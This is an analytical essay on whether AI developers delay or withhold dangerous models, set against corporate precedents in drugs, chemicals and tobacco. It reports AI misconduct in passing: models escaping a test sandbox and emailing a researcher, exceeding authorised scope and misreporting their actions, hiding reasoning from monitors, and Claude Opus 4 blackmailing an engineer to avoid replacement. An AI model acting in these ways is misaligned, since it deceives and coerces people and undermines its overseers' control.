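Investors can also badly underestimate the harm. The drug company A. H. Robins lost about $150 million in market value when it withdrew the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, in 1974. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated Robins's eventual costs, including lawsuits, at about $38 million in 1974 terms, and suggested that shareholders had lost more than the harm was worth. But Robins went bankrupt in 1985, and injured women eventually received a compensation fund of almost $2.5 billion. Discounted from 1989 to 1974 at Jarrell and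 Peltzman's rate of 10 per cent a year, the fund was worth about $590 million, or four times the fall in market value.

Shareholders lose money when a firm announces a recall, whether or not the recall prevents harm. A large expected loss gives the firm a reason to test its product carefully before selling it, but also a reason to keep quiet if it privately finds a defect once the product is on sale.

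Suppose an early recall would cost a firm E. If it waits, there is a probability q that outsiders discover the defect, in which case it loses L. Waiting is cheaper if

qL < E.

If an early recall costs a firm 6 per cent of its value and a forced one costs 12 per cent, waiting has the lower expected cost unless the firm thinks the chance of discovery is at least 50 per cent.

Investors and customers may react differently to voluntary recalls. In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (2009), Chen, Ganesan and Liu studied recalls of American consumer products between 1996 and 2007, and found that share prices fell more when firms acted proactively than when they waited. They suggest that investors see an early recall as a sign of a serious problem. In experiments by Siomkos and Kurzbard (1994), people saw a product as less dangerous when its maker had recalled it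 voluntarily. An executive who expects to keep her customers for decades therefore has more reason to recall early than one who has to protect this month's share price.

Firm size also matters. Food Safety News' *Five major factors impact economic costs of meat, poultry recalls* (2015) reports that researchers concluded a large, diversified company may absorb the losses from a serious recall, while a smaller one that relies on the recalled product may go bankrupt.

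### Conditions that made restraint easier

Every firm that gave up revenue had something else to sell. Johnson & Johnson offered customers tablets in exchange for their capsules, DuPont was developing new refrigerants, and CVS filled prescriptions. The product each firm gave up was a small part of its business. Tylenol was the largest, at 7 per cent of sales. Johnson & Johnson's chief executive, James Burke, said he didn't care what it cost to fix the problem.

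A brand that depended on trust helped Johnson & Johnson and CVS, which sell to people who are ill or worried about becoming ill. Rules that bound competitors were crucial for DuPont, since customers would otherwise have bought cheaper CFCs elsewhere. Such rules also helped Johnson & Johnson, because the FDA soon required tamper-resistant packaging industry-wide. Expected liability seems to have mattered less in these cases than in the withdrawal of the morning-sickness drug Bendectin.

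But these conditions don't guarantee restraint. DuPont kept using the "forever chemical" PFOA for decades despite its toxicologists' findings, even though PFOA contributed little to its revenue. Johnson & Johnson sold baby powder made from talc, a mineral that can be contaminated with asbestos. Few products depend more on parents' trust, and by 2020 the powder brought in only about 0.5 per cent of the company's American consumer-health sales. Yet the company stopped selling it in North America only that year, and elsewhere only in 2023, after thousands of lawsuits. It still maintains that the powder was safe.

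The same two companies each held back in one case and carried on in another, so a developer's general reputation for responsibility is a poor guide to its next decision. The difference may be that the Chicago deaths were public, sudden and easy to trace, while any harm from talc or PFOA would take years to appear and be easier to dispute.

### What a frontier developer has

A frontier developer has some of the conditions for restraint. Its business customers give it private data and let its models work on their systems, so it depends on their trust. It faces lawsuits over harm to users, although how much liability courts will impose is still uncertain. It also has a partial substitute, because it can keep selling its previous model or offer the new one only to selected customers.

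A frontier AI developer's rivals are not bound by the same rule, since the White House Accord has no enforcement mechanism. If its newest model is its main source of revenue, the developer also lacks the cushion of other revenue that every firm in these cases had. If that model would bring in 60 per cent of its revenue, and half of the customers who want it would settle for the previous one, withholding it would cost 30 per cent of revenue, nearly twenty times the share that CVS gave up. The older model also becomes a weaker substitute over time, because customers who would accept it this month may leave once a rival releases a better one.

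Withholding an unreleased model is easier in one respect than it was for CVS to stop selling tobacco, because the developer has no existing customers to turn away. It gives up only expected revenue, and executives can lower a forecast without reporting a fall in sales. Developers are therefore more likely to delay a model before release than to withdraw it afterwards, unless investors are already counting on the launch.

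Holding back a model also costs some developers more than others. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they could delay a model without threatening the rest of the company, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides access to their models. If all four delayed a comparable model for the same length of time, the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic would be stronger evidence that a company was willing to put safety before revenue.

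## What AI developers have done when warned, 2019–2026

Since 2019, AI developers have made at least twelve publicly known decisions about a model after a warning that it might be dangerous. In three, the developer went ahead as planned. In the other nine, it held something back, and in at least seven of those the public later got the same model or a close successor.

The table sorts the decisions into four kinds. "Ship" means the developer released the model without delaying or restricting it in response to the warning. "Restrict" means it released the model with restrictions, "delay" means it postponed the release, and "withhold" means it never released that model. If a developer postponed a model and then restricted it, the decision counts as "restrict".

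| Model | Warning and its source | Decision | Cost to the developer | Restraint lasted | Released instead or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Mass-produced fake text; own staff | Delay | Small, with nothing on sale | 9 months | Smaller versions, then the full model |
| Bing chatbot (Microsoft, 2023) | Erratic answers; a test user and OpenAI | Ship | None | None | A version with shorter conversations |
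| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025) | Help with biological weapons; own safety team | Delay | A few days' sales | Almost a week | The same model |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI, 2025) | Behaviour seemed slightly off; own testers | Ship | None | None | The previous version, after a rollback |
| Open models (OpenAI, 2025) | Unfinished tests; own staff | Delay | Small | About 3 weeks | The same models |
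| Grok image tools (xAI, 2025) | Fake nude pictures; a watchdog group | Ship | None | None | A restricted version, five months later |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google, 2025) | Unfinished tests; own staff | Delay | Small | About 2 weeks | The same model |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Skill at hacking; own tests | Restrict | Part of a lead of several months, by its own estimate | About 4 months, by its own dating | Claude Fable 5, with safeguards |
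| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | "Critical" hacking ability; own tests | Restrict | Four weeks, and some uses in security work | Cyber limits remained after launch | A version that refuses advanced hacking requests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Exceeding its authority; own tests | Withhold | A planned launch | No release of that model | GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later |
| Muse (Meta, 2026) | Safety and security concerns; own staff | Delay | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
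| New frontier models (Anthropic, November 2026) | Weak detection of misuse; own staff | Delay | "Costly delays", by its own account | Open-ended | Claude Fable 5.2, three weeks earlier |

These warnings vary widely in strength. OpenAI's "Critical" rating was a finding about a particular model, while the delays to Gemini 3 Deep Think and OpenAI's open models gave the companies time to finish tests that might have found no problems.

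### From GPT-2 to Grok

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing English, but published only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built their own copy, using computing they valued at about $50,000. OpenAI had no product on sale in 2019, so it lost little by waiting nine months, and the case is weak evidence of how a company with customers would act.

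When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, it had a competitor and had already been warned about the product. In November 2022, a user who had met an early version complained on a Microsoft support forum that it was rude and unreliable. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had also advised Microsoft to take more time over the chatbot. Within days of the launch, the chatbot had sent threats to several users and messages urging a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. On 17 February, after these exchanges appeared in newspapers, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, which it could have done at launch.

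Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) relays Bloomberg's account of a more careful decision under similar pressure. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered further tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than the team had feared. Amodei called the delay "painful". Because the results were good, we can't tell what Anthropic would have done if they had been bad and the repair had needed three months.

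That year, Google also waited for safety evaluations before releasing Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*.

xAI's image tools for its Grok chatbot are the closest match in the table to the industrial precedents. When the company introduced them in August 2025 with a "spicy" setting, a watchdog group called the Midas Project warned that people would use them to make fake nude pictures of real people. xAI kept them on sale. In late December, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and in some cases children. xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and a few days later said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation.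 The warning had been specific and correct, and the company acted on it only after the harm was public.

### Mythos Preview and the three Astras

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that researchers asked an early version to try to break out of its test environment and contact one of them, Sam Bowman, and that it emailed him.

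Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but gave it to more than 40 organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company expected rivals to release comparable models in six to eighteen months. Critics, including Freedom Bunker's partisan *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), have pointed out that the restriction partly failed on the first day, when members of a Discord group gained access without permission. Anthropic then became the first company to sell a model of this class to the public when it released Fable 5, with safeguards, on 9 June.

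Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. If he is right, this is the largest sacrifice in the table. But only Anthropic knows how far ahead it was and how soon it could have sold the model without the safeguards.

OpenAI faced a similar problem in August, when it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. It paused parts of the work but said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI had therefore decided to release Astra before it finished assessing how dangerous it was, and had left only the date and the restrictions undecided.

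On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating and said it would at first limit the strongest hacking functions to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). The release began two days later. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, the public version refuses requests such as writing a working exploit for a software flaw, and OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists a less restricted version.

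GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model in the table that its developer withheld outright. On 28 September Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope its users had authorised and for reporting honestly what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying in scope and "laziness", meaning a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which made it more useful but apparently also more likely to do things nobody had authorised.

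Holding the agent back was less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it first appears. An agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, but business customers would also complain about it, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to release it.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers and to companies that build on its models. The Russian-language site InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model is also at the "Critical" level for hacking and is OpenAI's first public model at the "High" level for speeding up AI development. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. It presumably also relied on its own judgement that the new model stays in scope better than the one it shelved.

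### Google and Meta by the same standard

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Critics of Amodei's proposals have contrasted Google's pace with his call to slow down.

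But Kilpatrick's remark was general, like Amodei's September essay on pacing. Ten days after that essay, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Sol within minutes. If the Gemini 4 releases count as going ahead after a warning, those two launches do as well. The table leaves out all of them because no specific public warning about the models themselves seems to have come first. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, answered the charge of inconsistency by telling CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing". That is a fair description of the essay, which also means nobody should have read it as a promise to launch less.

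Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. The example supported his suggestion at the time that the industry did not need a collective slowdown, so it warrants the same skepticism as Amodei's estimate of what Mythos cost.

The warnings recorded for a company also depend on how thoroughly it tests for danger and whether it publishes the results. The evidence against releasing Astra came from OpenAI, which tested the model for hacking ability and published the rating. A developer that ran fewer tests or kept the results private could release an equally dangerous model without appearing in the table.

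### Pauses in training

A developer that pauses training delays its next model but can keep selling its current ones. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Fortune (2026)). Both companies were reportedly preparing to list their shares. OpenAI announced another pause in late September, and a document it produced on 18 November mentioned its pauses in internal training and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Exame (2026). Anthropic also suspended some tests that gave its models internet access.

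The timing of Anthropic's summer pause shows how little outsiders can see. On 14 August the company published a 186-page risk report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). It disclosed the training pause about two weeks later. If that pause lasted several weeks, it had probably begun by the time the report came out. The two statements are consistent, because the pause covered only some of the training. But someone who read the coverage of the report in August would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic wasn't.

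On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He said Anthropic would wait longer if its work on security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) was not good enough by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was using the time to move engineers to safety and security projects, with dozens already moved and more than 100 others being moved. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

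How far a six-week delay sets a developer back depends on its competitors. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead, provided nobody else slowed down. OpenAI had also lost time to its own pauses that autumn, so Anthropic probably lost less ground.

### A delay that nobody outside can check

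Anthropic had never published the November date. The newsletter Tech Trenches argues that the delay is impossible to audit, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original plan and the change, and will decide for itself when the work is good enough. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and now need its computers for the later stages of training, in which case the gap would have occurred anyway.

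The announcement of this delay is weak evidence that Anthropic puts safety first, because schedules slip in every industry and a company can describe a slip as caution. Suppose that 80 per cent of developers who put safety first would announce a delay like this one, and that 40 per cent of other developers would too. The announcement is then twice as likely from the first group, so someone who had thought Anthropic equally likely to belong to either group should raise the probability that it puts safety first from 50 to 67 per cent.

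There are two reasons to think the delay is real, though neither shows why Anthropic moved the date. First, Anthropic had told investors in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had put off pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, and so believes the company did move something. Second, another LessWrong reader argued that hundreds of employees would know if the announcement were a sham, and one of them would probably say so.

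In a statement to Axios, Anthropic responded to doubts about its priorities by saying that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and cited the pretraining delay as an example. This repeats a claim the critics can't check. Amodei's better answer is that Anthropic has begun admitting embedded evaluators. He also concedes the critics' general point, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

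The evaluators' access has limits. The research organisation METR spent about eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. thezvi complains that evaluators are not getting the full access the developers promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

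An evaluator could verify a delay without publishing anything sensitive. A developer could give the evaluator its training schedule in advance, and the evaluator could later confirm whether the company had moved the date and what it had done before starting. Outsiders would then have known whether Anthropic had delayed training, though not its motive.

### Why developers held back

Developers say their restraint reflects a judgement about safety, and some of it probably does. Reed Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, thinks Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". But a company can sincerely worry about a model and still hold it back only when doing so is convenient. If convenience is the deciding factor, the restraint will end when holding back becomes expensive.

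Critics most often suspect that the motive is publicity. In April, Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) pointed out that withholding Mythos was an unusual stance for a company preparing to sell shares, but could pay off in the long run. Tech Trenches compares the dates of Anthropic's warnings with those of its launches and financing, and finds them close together every time.

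We should expect Amodei's two essays on pacing to fall close to major company events even if nobody planned the timing. The essays were published on 12 September and 30 November 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic launched models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days in that period, 69 fall within eleven days of at least one of those events, so an essay published on a random day would have had an 86 per cent chance of falling that close to one.

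The share price doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the second essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster, but MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

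There is better evidence that developers hold back when they have something else to sell. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra. By the time GPT-6.2 came out, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of model quality, and Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it on some coding tests, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (*OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表*, 2026). Anthropic announced its hold on new frontier releases three weeks after launching Fable 5.2, which led the same index with 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 60.

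Both companies held back while they had a new flagship on sale, and OpenAI released its next one after rivals had overtaken the last. We'd expect this if companies find it easier to hold a model back when they have another to sell. But OpenAI may have needed the seven weeks to repair the fault, so we can't tell from its case which explanation is right. Anthropic's hold could help distinguish them if a rival overtakes Fable 5.2 while Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its detection of misuse.

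A developer might also skip releasing a powerful model because it is expensive to run and uses a lot of scarce computing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Astra outscored GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, and OpenAI cut its prices by 20 per cent. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as expensive as its predecessor, OpenAI had a financial reason to wait for the cheaper model. This is a guess, because GPT-6.1 Astra's running costs are not public. The explanation also fits Anthropic's pretraining delay badly, because that delay doesn't avoid any serving costs.

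Concern about security explains that delay better. Anthropic told its investors that the reason was protection against theft, and Amodei put the security of the weights alongside alignment. A thief who copied the weights could do great harm to other people, but would also take the company's most valuable property. Improved security therefore shows that a developer protects its own property, but is weaker evidence that it would give up revenue to protect other people.

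Fear of the government may have contributed after June, when an official order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. A developer that saw this would have had a reason to limit Astra's hacking functions before anyone asked. The order can't explain the restriction on Mythos Preview, which came two months earlier. David Sacks has made nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic uses fear to get regulation it wants. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes his phrase "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to shape rules that would burden competitors. That would be a motive for issuing warnings, but it would be a motive for costly delays only if the company thought warnings alone would persuade nobody.

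### What the count can and cannot show

In the twelve decisions, developers chose to ship three times, restrict twice, delay six times and withhold once. The one-quarter share that shipped is not a reliable estimate of how often warned developers ship.

The known cases are a biased sample because companies announce their own restraint, while a decision to ship despite an internal warning usually stays secret unless something goes wrong or an employee talks. We know about the testers' doubts over GPT-4o only because OpenAI wrote about them after a widely noticed failure. The records of asbestos and tobacco have the opposite bias, since restraint went unrecorded there. Some restraint by AI developers surely goes unreported too, when a developer drops a model that nobody outside the company had heard of.

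The total also depends on what counts as a warning. Including general warnings would add Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and the four Gemini 4 models, doubling the share of cases in which developers shipped from 3 in 12 to 9 in 18. The decisions are also not independent, because OpenAI made five of the twelve and Anthropic three, and decisions made in the same few months of 2026 were partly responses to one another.

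The order of events within each case is more informative. Developers shipped despite warnings in three cases (Bing, GPT-4o and Grok). In seven of the other nine, they restricted the model first and shipped later. The remaining two are Anthropic's latest hold, which was still in force in early December, and the Muse delay, whose outcome is unclear. In four of the seven (GPT-2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's open models and Deep Think), the developer waited, found less danger than it had feared or finished its tests, and then released the model. With Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, the developer blocked the dangerous functions for most users. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it built a replacement.

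The second description therefore fits better. It also distinguishes AI developers from the asbestos makers, who kept selling much the same mineral for decades. As far as the public record shows, no developer in those seven cases waited and then sold an unchanged model that its own tests had found too dangerous. However, no developer in those cases had to decide what to do when no safeguard worked and no replacement was ready. The longest delay was nine months, for GPT-2, and the laboratory that made it had nothing to sell.

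### The employees' doubts

That harder test may be close, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies have models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some of the models have hidden their reasoning in tests or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want to keep future frontier models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

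OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the report names none of the employees and includes no response from executives to the specific charge about profit. That charge is a prediction about what executives will do, and as of 24 November neither company had released the models. OpenAI had begun offering a new conversational version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before, but Exame notes that this is separate from the unreleased systems.

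If the sources are right, these employees have given the same kind of warning as in the precedents. They warned from inside the firm about particular models whose test results they had seen. Publishing the report also made it harder for executives to say later that nobody had told them.

A developer that keeps a model internal gives up less than it might seem, because the model can still be useful to it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and the company got the publicity without selling the model. In August Anthropic described another unreleased model, "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data. The table leaves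 out Model 2 because Anthropic said it was one of many exploratory models that it never intended to sell. But if a developer withheld its strongest model from the public over safety and used it internally in the same way, a table of releases would count that as restraint, even though the internal use would still put the developer and everyone else at risk.

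## Concealment of companies' own risk research

The public learned of the doubts inside OpenAI and Anthropic because more than two dozen people talked to a reporter. In several of the precedents, outsiders didn't learn what a company knew until decades later, after lawsuits forced it to hand over its files. If AI developers conceal findings in the same way, the public record omits some of their worst release decisions.

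"Concealment" can mean at least five different things:

- Hiding findings: the company has evidence of harm and keeps it secret.
- Delaying disclosure: it publishes the evidence later than it could have.
- Declining to study a risk: it avoids producing the evidence at all.
- Funding doubt: it pays for research or publicity that makes other people's evidence look weak.
- Silencing staff: it uses contracts, threats or dismissal to stop employees talking.

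Whether a company hides evidence of risk or disputes it probably depends on who else can get that evidence. Hiding a test result works well if nobody else can run the test. Once outsiders have published the same result, the company has to dispute it instead.

### Tobacco: findings that a court tested

The firmest evidence comes from the US government's fraud case against the cigarette makers, which Judge Gladys Kessler decided in 2006. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* reproduces parts of the 2009 appeal ruling that upheld most of her judgment. Kessler found that the companies' own research had established that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive, and that people inside the companies knew these results well. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women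 or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier.

Kessler also found that the companies had suppressed and stopped research and destroyed documents, partly to protect themselves in court. The appeal judges noted that her evidence of what senior executives knew was mostly circumstantial, but still concluded that the case concerned "deceits perpetrated with knowledge of their falsity" (quoted in *Compromise or Capitulation?*).

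Medical journals had already linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, so hiding their own results could not have been enough for the cigarette makers. They therefore also funded efforts to cast doubt on the link. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the publicist John W. Hill persuaded the companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. The research committee they announced in the Frank Statement helped amplify the views of scientists who were sceptical of the link.

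Philip Morris also silenced one of its own scientists, Victor DeNoble. In 1983 it made him withdraw a paper showing that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, and the next year it closed his laboratory. A confidentiality agreement barred him from discussing the work until 1994, when the company released him from it and he testified to Congress.

### Exxon published, DuPont kept quiet

Exxon published much of its climate research, though it is often cited as a company that hid what it knew. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every known warming forecast that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Ten of the 16 matched the observed warming, or ten of 12 if each graph or table is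 counted only once. The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists.

Exxon's scientists knew roughly what other climate scientists knew, and anyone could read their papers. The problem was the company's public statements, which were closer to promoting doubt than to hiding findings. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was not enough scientific understanding to make reasonable predictions.

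The legal position is also weaker than in the tobacco case. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the claims of deception in those suits are allegations. In 2019 a New York court rejected a securities fraud case against ExxonMobil, although that case concerned what the company had told investors about future climate costs.

DuPont came much closer to simply hiding what it knew. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, read 39 documents from DuPont and 3M, the two largest American makers of PFAS. By 1970 DuPont's laboratory had found that C8 (also called PFOA) was "highly toxic when inhaled". Around 1980 the company asked about pregnancies among exposed workers. Two of eight babies had eye defects, and 3M had seen eye changes in the fetuses of exposed rats. If about 3 per cent of babies normally have a serious defect,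 two or more of eight would have one by chance about 2 per cent of the time. DuPont moved women away from the chemical, but in 1981 told employees that it knew of no evidence of birth defects caused by C8 at its plant.

DuPont also found unusually high liver enzymes in workers near the Teflon process. It sent the samples to two laboratories, which measured similar trends but defined "normal" differently. DuPont adopted the more permissive definition. A manager could have sincerely believed the stricter definition was wrong, so this choice is harder to call concealment than the message about birth defects.

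Gaber and her co-authors conclude that the PFAS makers relied more on "the production of silence" than on manufacturing doubt. That makes sense, because there was little outside evidence to dispute. A search of the medical literature found only 66 pre-1980 papers on the chemicals' toxicity. However, the 39 documents they analysed came from a lawyer who was suing DuPont, so they are not a complete record. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused DuPont of illegally withholding its findings. The company settled in 2005 for $16.45 million, less than 2 per cent of one year's revenue from PFOA, and no court ruled on the accusation.

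### Meta's research on young users

Meta's case is more recent, and much of it is still in dispute. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company, then called Facebook. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook did not dispute that the slides were real, but said the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. It added that on 11 of 12 issues, girls who struggled with them were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt.

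In September 2025, two former researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta's lawyers had interfered with studies of children using its virtual reality headsets. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022. That November, Reuters reported that school districts suing Meta had alleged in a court filing that the company cancelled a 2020 study after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

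These are allegations by people with a grievance or a claim for damages. A ruling by a judge in Washington in October 2025 carries more weight. She refused to let Meta keep its lawyers' advice to researchers confidential, because she found enough evidence that the lawyers had advised them to block or remove findings to limit liability. But that was a preliminary decision about evidence, and didn't settle whether Meta had broken the law.

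### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why customers should distrust a company that says nothing. Suppose a test gives every product a safety score from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and may publish it or keep quiet, but can't lie. If customers assume that a silent company's product is average, companies with scores above 50 will publish. Customers then work out that the silent ones average 25, so companies above 25 publish too. This continues until only a company with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

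DuPont kept its findings quiet for decades without customers drawing this conclusion. Ronald Dye explained in 1985 how that can happen. If outsiders don't know whether a company has any results, a company with bad ones can pass for a company with none. Let p be the probability that a company has run the test, and rescale the scores to run evenly from 0 to 1. A company that has a result will publish it only if its score is above

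t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If half of all companies run the test, those that score below a threshold, t, of 0.41 stay silent. If 90 per cent run it, t is still 0.24, so roughly the worst quarter of results go unpublished. In that case, about two-thirds of the silent companies would be hiding a bad score, and the rest would have no score to publish.

A company's silence about a risk is stronger evidence of bad findings when it is more likely that the company has studied that risk. Few outsiders suspected in 1981 that DuPont was counting birth defects, so they could infer nothing from its silence. Frontier developers are known to test their models for hacking ability and help with biological weapons. If a developer releases a powerful model without publishing those results, it probably got bad results or skipped the tests. We know much less about whether developers study loneliness among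 their users, so silence on that subject is weaker evidence.

### When a company is better off not knowing

A company can avoid having bad results by not looking for them. Suppose a test on a product already on sale costs c and has a probability b of finding a danger. A finding lets the company fix the product and save K in future damages. But it also creates a document, and if a plaintiff's lawyer gets hold of it, with probability q, a jury may add a penalty P because the company knew. Testing is in the company's interest only if

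b(K − qP) > c.

With b at 0.2, K at $100 million, q at 0.3 and P at $400 million, the left-hand side is minus $4 million, so the company won't run the test even if it is free. Without the penalty, the same test would be worth $20 million. A law meant to punish companies for ignoring what they know can therefore discourage them from testing.

Courts and regulators try to stop companies from avoiding knowledge of risks by also holding them responsible for what they should have known, as the Environmental Protection Agency did when it accused DuPont. That works only if they can show what a reasonable company would have found. An organisation can also avoid knowledge without anyone deciding to. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the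 2011 Fukushima disaster.

Concealing their own risk research is the behaviour I would most expect from AI developers facing lawsuits over harm to users, although there is some evidence against it. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

### Developers that publish bad news

AI developers often report results that a cigarette maker would have concealed. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. The model received information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and in 84 per cent of runs it tried to blackmail him. Anthropic published this in the system card, its report on the model's tests and risks, on the day it released the model. OpenAI's head of safety systems has also publicly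 explained why GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. The Indian Express, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than OpenAI's earlier models.

But each developer decides what to test and when to publish. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks to publish its report. Hiscott (2025) argues in *Smokescreen* that AI companies have become increasingly opaque about their safety results since 2020, while doing a large share of the world's AI safety research. Even when a developer is candid about every test in a system card, outsiders may still be unable to tell what it chose not to test.

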